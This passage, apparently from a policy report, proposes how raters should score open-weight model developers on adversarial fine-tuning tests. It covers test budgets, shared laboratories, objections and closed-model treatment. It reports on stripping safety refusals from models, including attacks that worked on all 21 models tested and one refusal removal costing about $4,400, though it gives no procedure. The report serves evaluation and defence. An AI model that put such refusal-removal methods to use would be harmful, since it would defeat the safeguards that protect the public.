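Inkling is a borderline case. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data from other open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training. Learning from another model's answers is different from starting with its weights. Thinking Machines trained a new model with its own mix of abilities, so the company couldn't have relied on a test of Kimi K2.5, even if Moonshot AI had published one.

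Most firms that modify models are too small to appear in company ratings. In an article on terrorist misuse, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, calls for obligations that extend to companies that run models for others. A rater could apply this by asking large hosting companies whether they check that a model has undergone an adversarial fine-tuning test before they offer it.

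### When the developer cannot pay

Mougan and colleagues say that regulators should weigh the burden of an evaluation against the developer's size, how it releases the model, and how far its constraints are self-inflicted. A large company that spends heavily on training but sets aside nothing for safety tests has created its own constraint, while a university laboratory may not have the money.

One option is to tie the test budget to the compute used in training. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. One per cent of that is 21,000 hours, which would cost about $62,000 at the November 2026 rental price. That would pay for about 1,600 supervised fine-tuning runs of the size estimated earlier, or a modest reinforcement learning project. One per cent isn't an outlandish share to spend on safety. Casper and colleagues note that a recent method for filtering dangerous material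 out of training data used less than 1% of the computing for the model itself.

An attacker's budget doesn't depend on the developer's size. A rater can excuse a small developer from the expensive test if its model fails the cheap ones. If the model does well on them, the rater should still give a low score when the developer has tried only a weak attack, because the score measures how much evidence exists. It would be better for somebody else to run the expensive test.

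Some of the tools for these tests already exist. Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench so that users can add new attacks and defences with little extra code. A small developer could use it to remove a model's refusals and check how much this damages the model's general ability. It wouldn't provide the dangerous biology data or the practice networks needed for capability training. Casper and colleagues also warn that no toolkit yet covers the full range of attacks.

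Governments are the most obvious candidates for the harder work. The UK AI Security Institute recommends giving auditors full access to open-weight models so they can estimate worst-case harm. But the institute and CAISI both tested GLM-5.2 only after its release, and neither tried to find the worst case. A government service that ran adversarial fine-tuning tests for small developers before release would be new.

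Companies that sell access to open-weight models also have a reason to test them. For example, the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned and published *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the security firm Superagent.sh wrote. Such studies can inform customers, but they come too late to affect the release, and Ubicloud has a commercial interest in the results.

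A shared laboratory could make the full test much cheaper. The WMDP data set cost more than $200,000 to make, and ten developers that split the cost of something similar would pay about $20,000 each. The laboratory could also reuse its practice networks and keep its most hazardous data in one secure place, though that place would be an attractive target for thieves. Developers would have to pay the same fee whatever the result. A small developer that used the laboratory could earn as high a score as a rich one that did the work itself, because the score would belong to the release.

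### Objections to having the criterion at all

A rating based only on whether a model's refusals survive an attack would give almost every model the same result. The TamperBench attacks worked on all 21 models, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. The Combating Terrorism Center's proposal to test resistance to abliteration before release could have the same problem, unless testers reported the resources the attack required instead of a pass or fail.

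A model's capabilities without refusals are much less predictable. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 completed some attacks that GLM-5.2 could not, although the same method would remove refusals from both.

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both got reassuring results before they released their models, which is a more serious reason to suspect that the results of such tests are decided in advance. Developers could be designing tests their models will pass. It could also be a selection effect, because a developer that gets an alarming result may withhold the weights and publish nothing. Raters could help settle this by giving developers the same credit for tests of models they decided not to release.

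Rich companies would find it easier to get a 3, but the lower levels are cheap. Anthropic removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400, so Z.ai could probably have spent a similar sum to earn a 1 for attacker budget. Publishing the number of training runs costs almost nothing. A small developer with a highly capable model would still be at a disadvantage until a shared laboratory exists, and a rater should say so next to the score.

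A developer could also run an excellent test, find that its model is dangerous, release it anyway and keep its high score. Taking points away for this would give a developer that expected a bad result good reason not to test, or to keep the result secret. It is better to score the release decision separately and print the test result next to both scores. A developer with 3 for testing and 0 for its release decision would then find it hard to advertise only its testing score.

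Developers will also learn how to score well on the scale. Casper and colleagues worry that without common tests, developers may game evaluations with superficial safeguards. But a developer could also game a common test by building in a defence that stops the standard attack and does little against others. To limit this, raters can change part of the test every year and ask for at least one attack that the developer didn't choose.

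Anyone can also repeat the attack on an open-weight model after release, which provides a check that closed models don't allow. If a university team with $5,000 elicits much more capability from a model than its developer did, the rater should lower the elicitation score and explain why. The threat of a public correction might discourage some developers from gaming the test, although few outsiders currently run such tests in the most dangerous areas.

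The last objection is that testing only open-weight models is unfair to their developers, because outsiders could fine-tune closed models too. Some companies let customers do this through an online service, and thieves could steal a closed model's weights.

Fine-tuning services carry some of the same risk as open-weight releases. Thinking Machines argues that they are riskier than ordinary online access but safer than releasing the weights, because the provider can monitor customers, keep its safeguards running and cut off accounts. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has an interest in this argument, but the reasoning is sound. A rater could ask providers to run the attacks that a customer could carry out through the service, with monitoring switched on.

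A thief can do anything with stolen weights that a downloader can do with open ones, so the risk of theft justifies running the full test on closed models too. But closed developers would use the result to decide how well to protect the weights, whereas open-weight developers would use it to decide whether to release them. Closed developers can also respond to later discoveries by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. It therefore makes sense to require the test for open-weight releases first and to count it under security for closed ones.

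A rater should mark this criterion as not applicable to closed developers and leave it out of their averages. Giving them full marks automatically would raise their ranking for doing nothing, and giving them 0 would take away points for a release they never made.

Some of the work would be easier at closed companies than it was a year ago. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes bringing in assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to work in a secure environment at the company, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. The programme covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and OpenAI doesn't present it as a test of open weights. But outsiders who can work inside a company could also examine its fine-tuning runs, which would make a 3 for outside review achievable.
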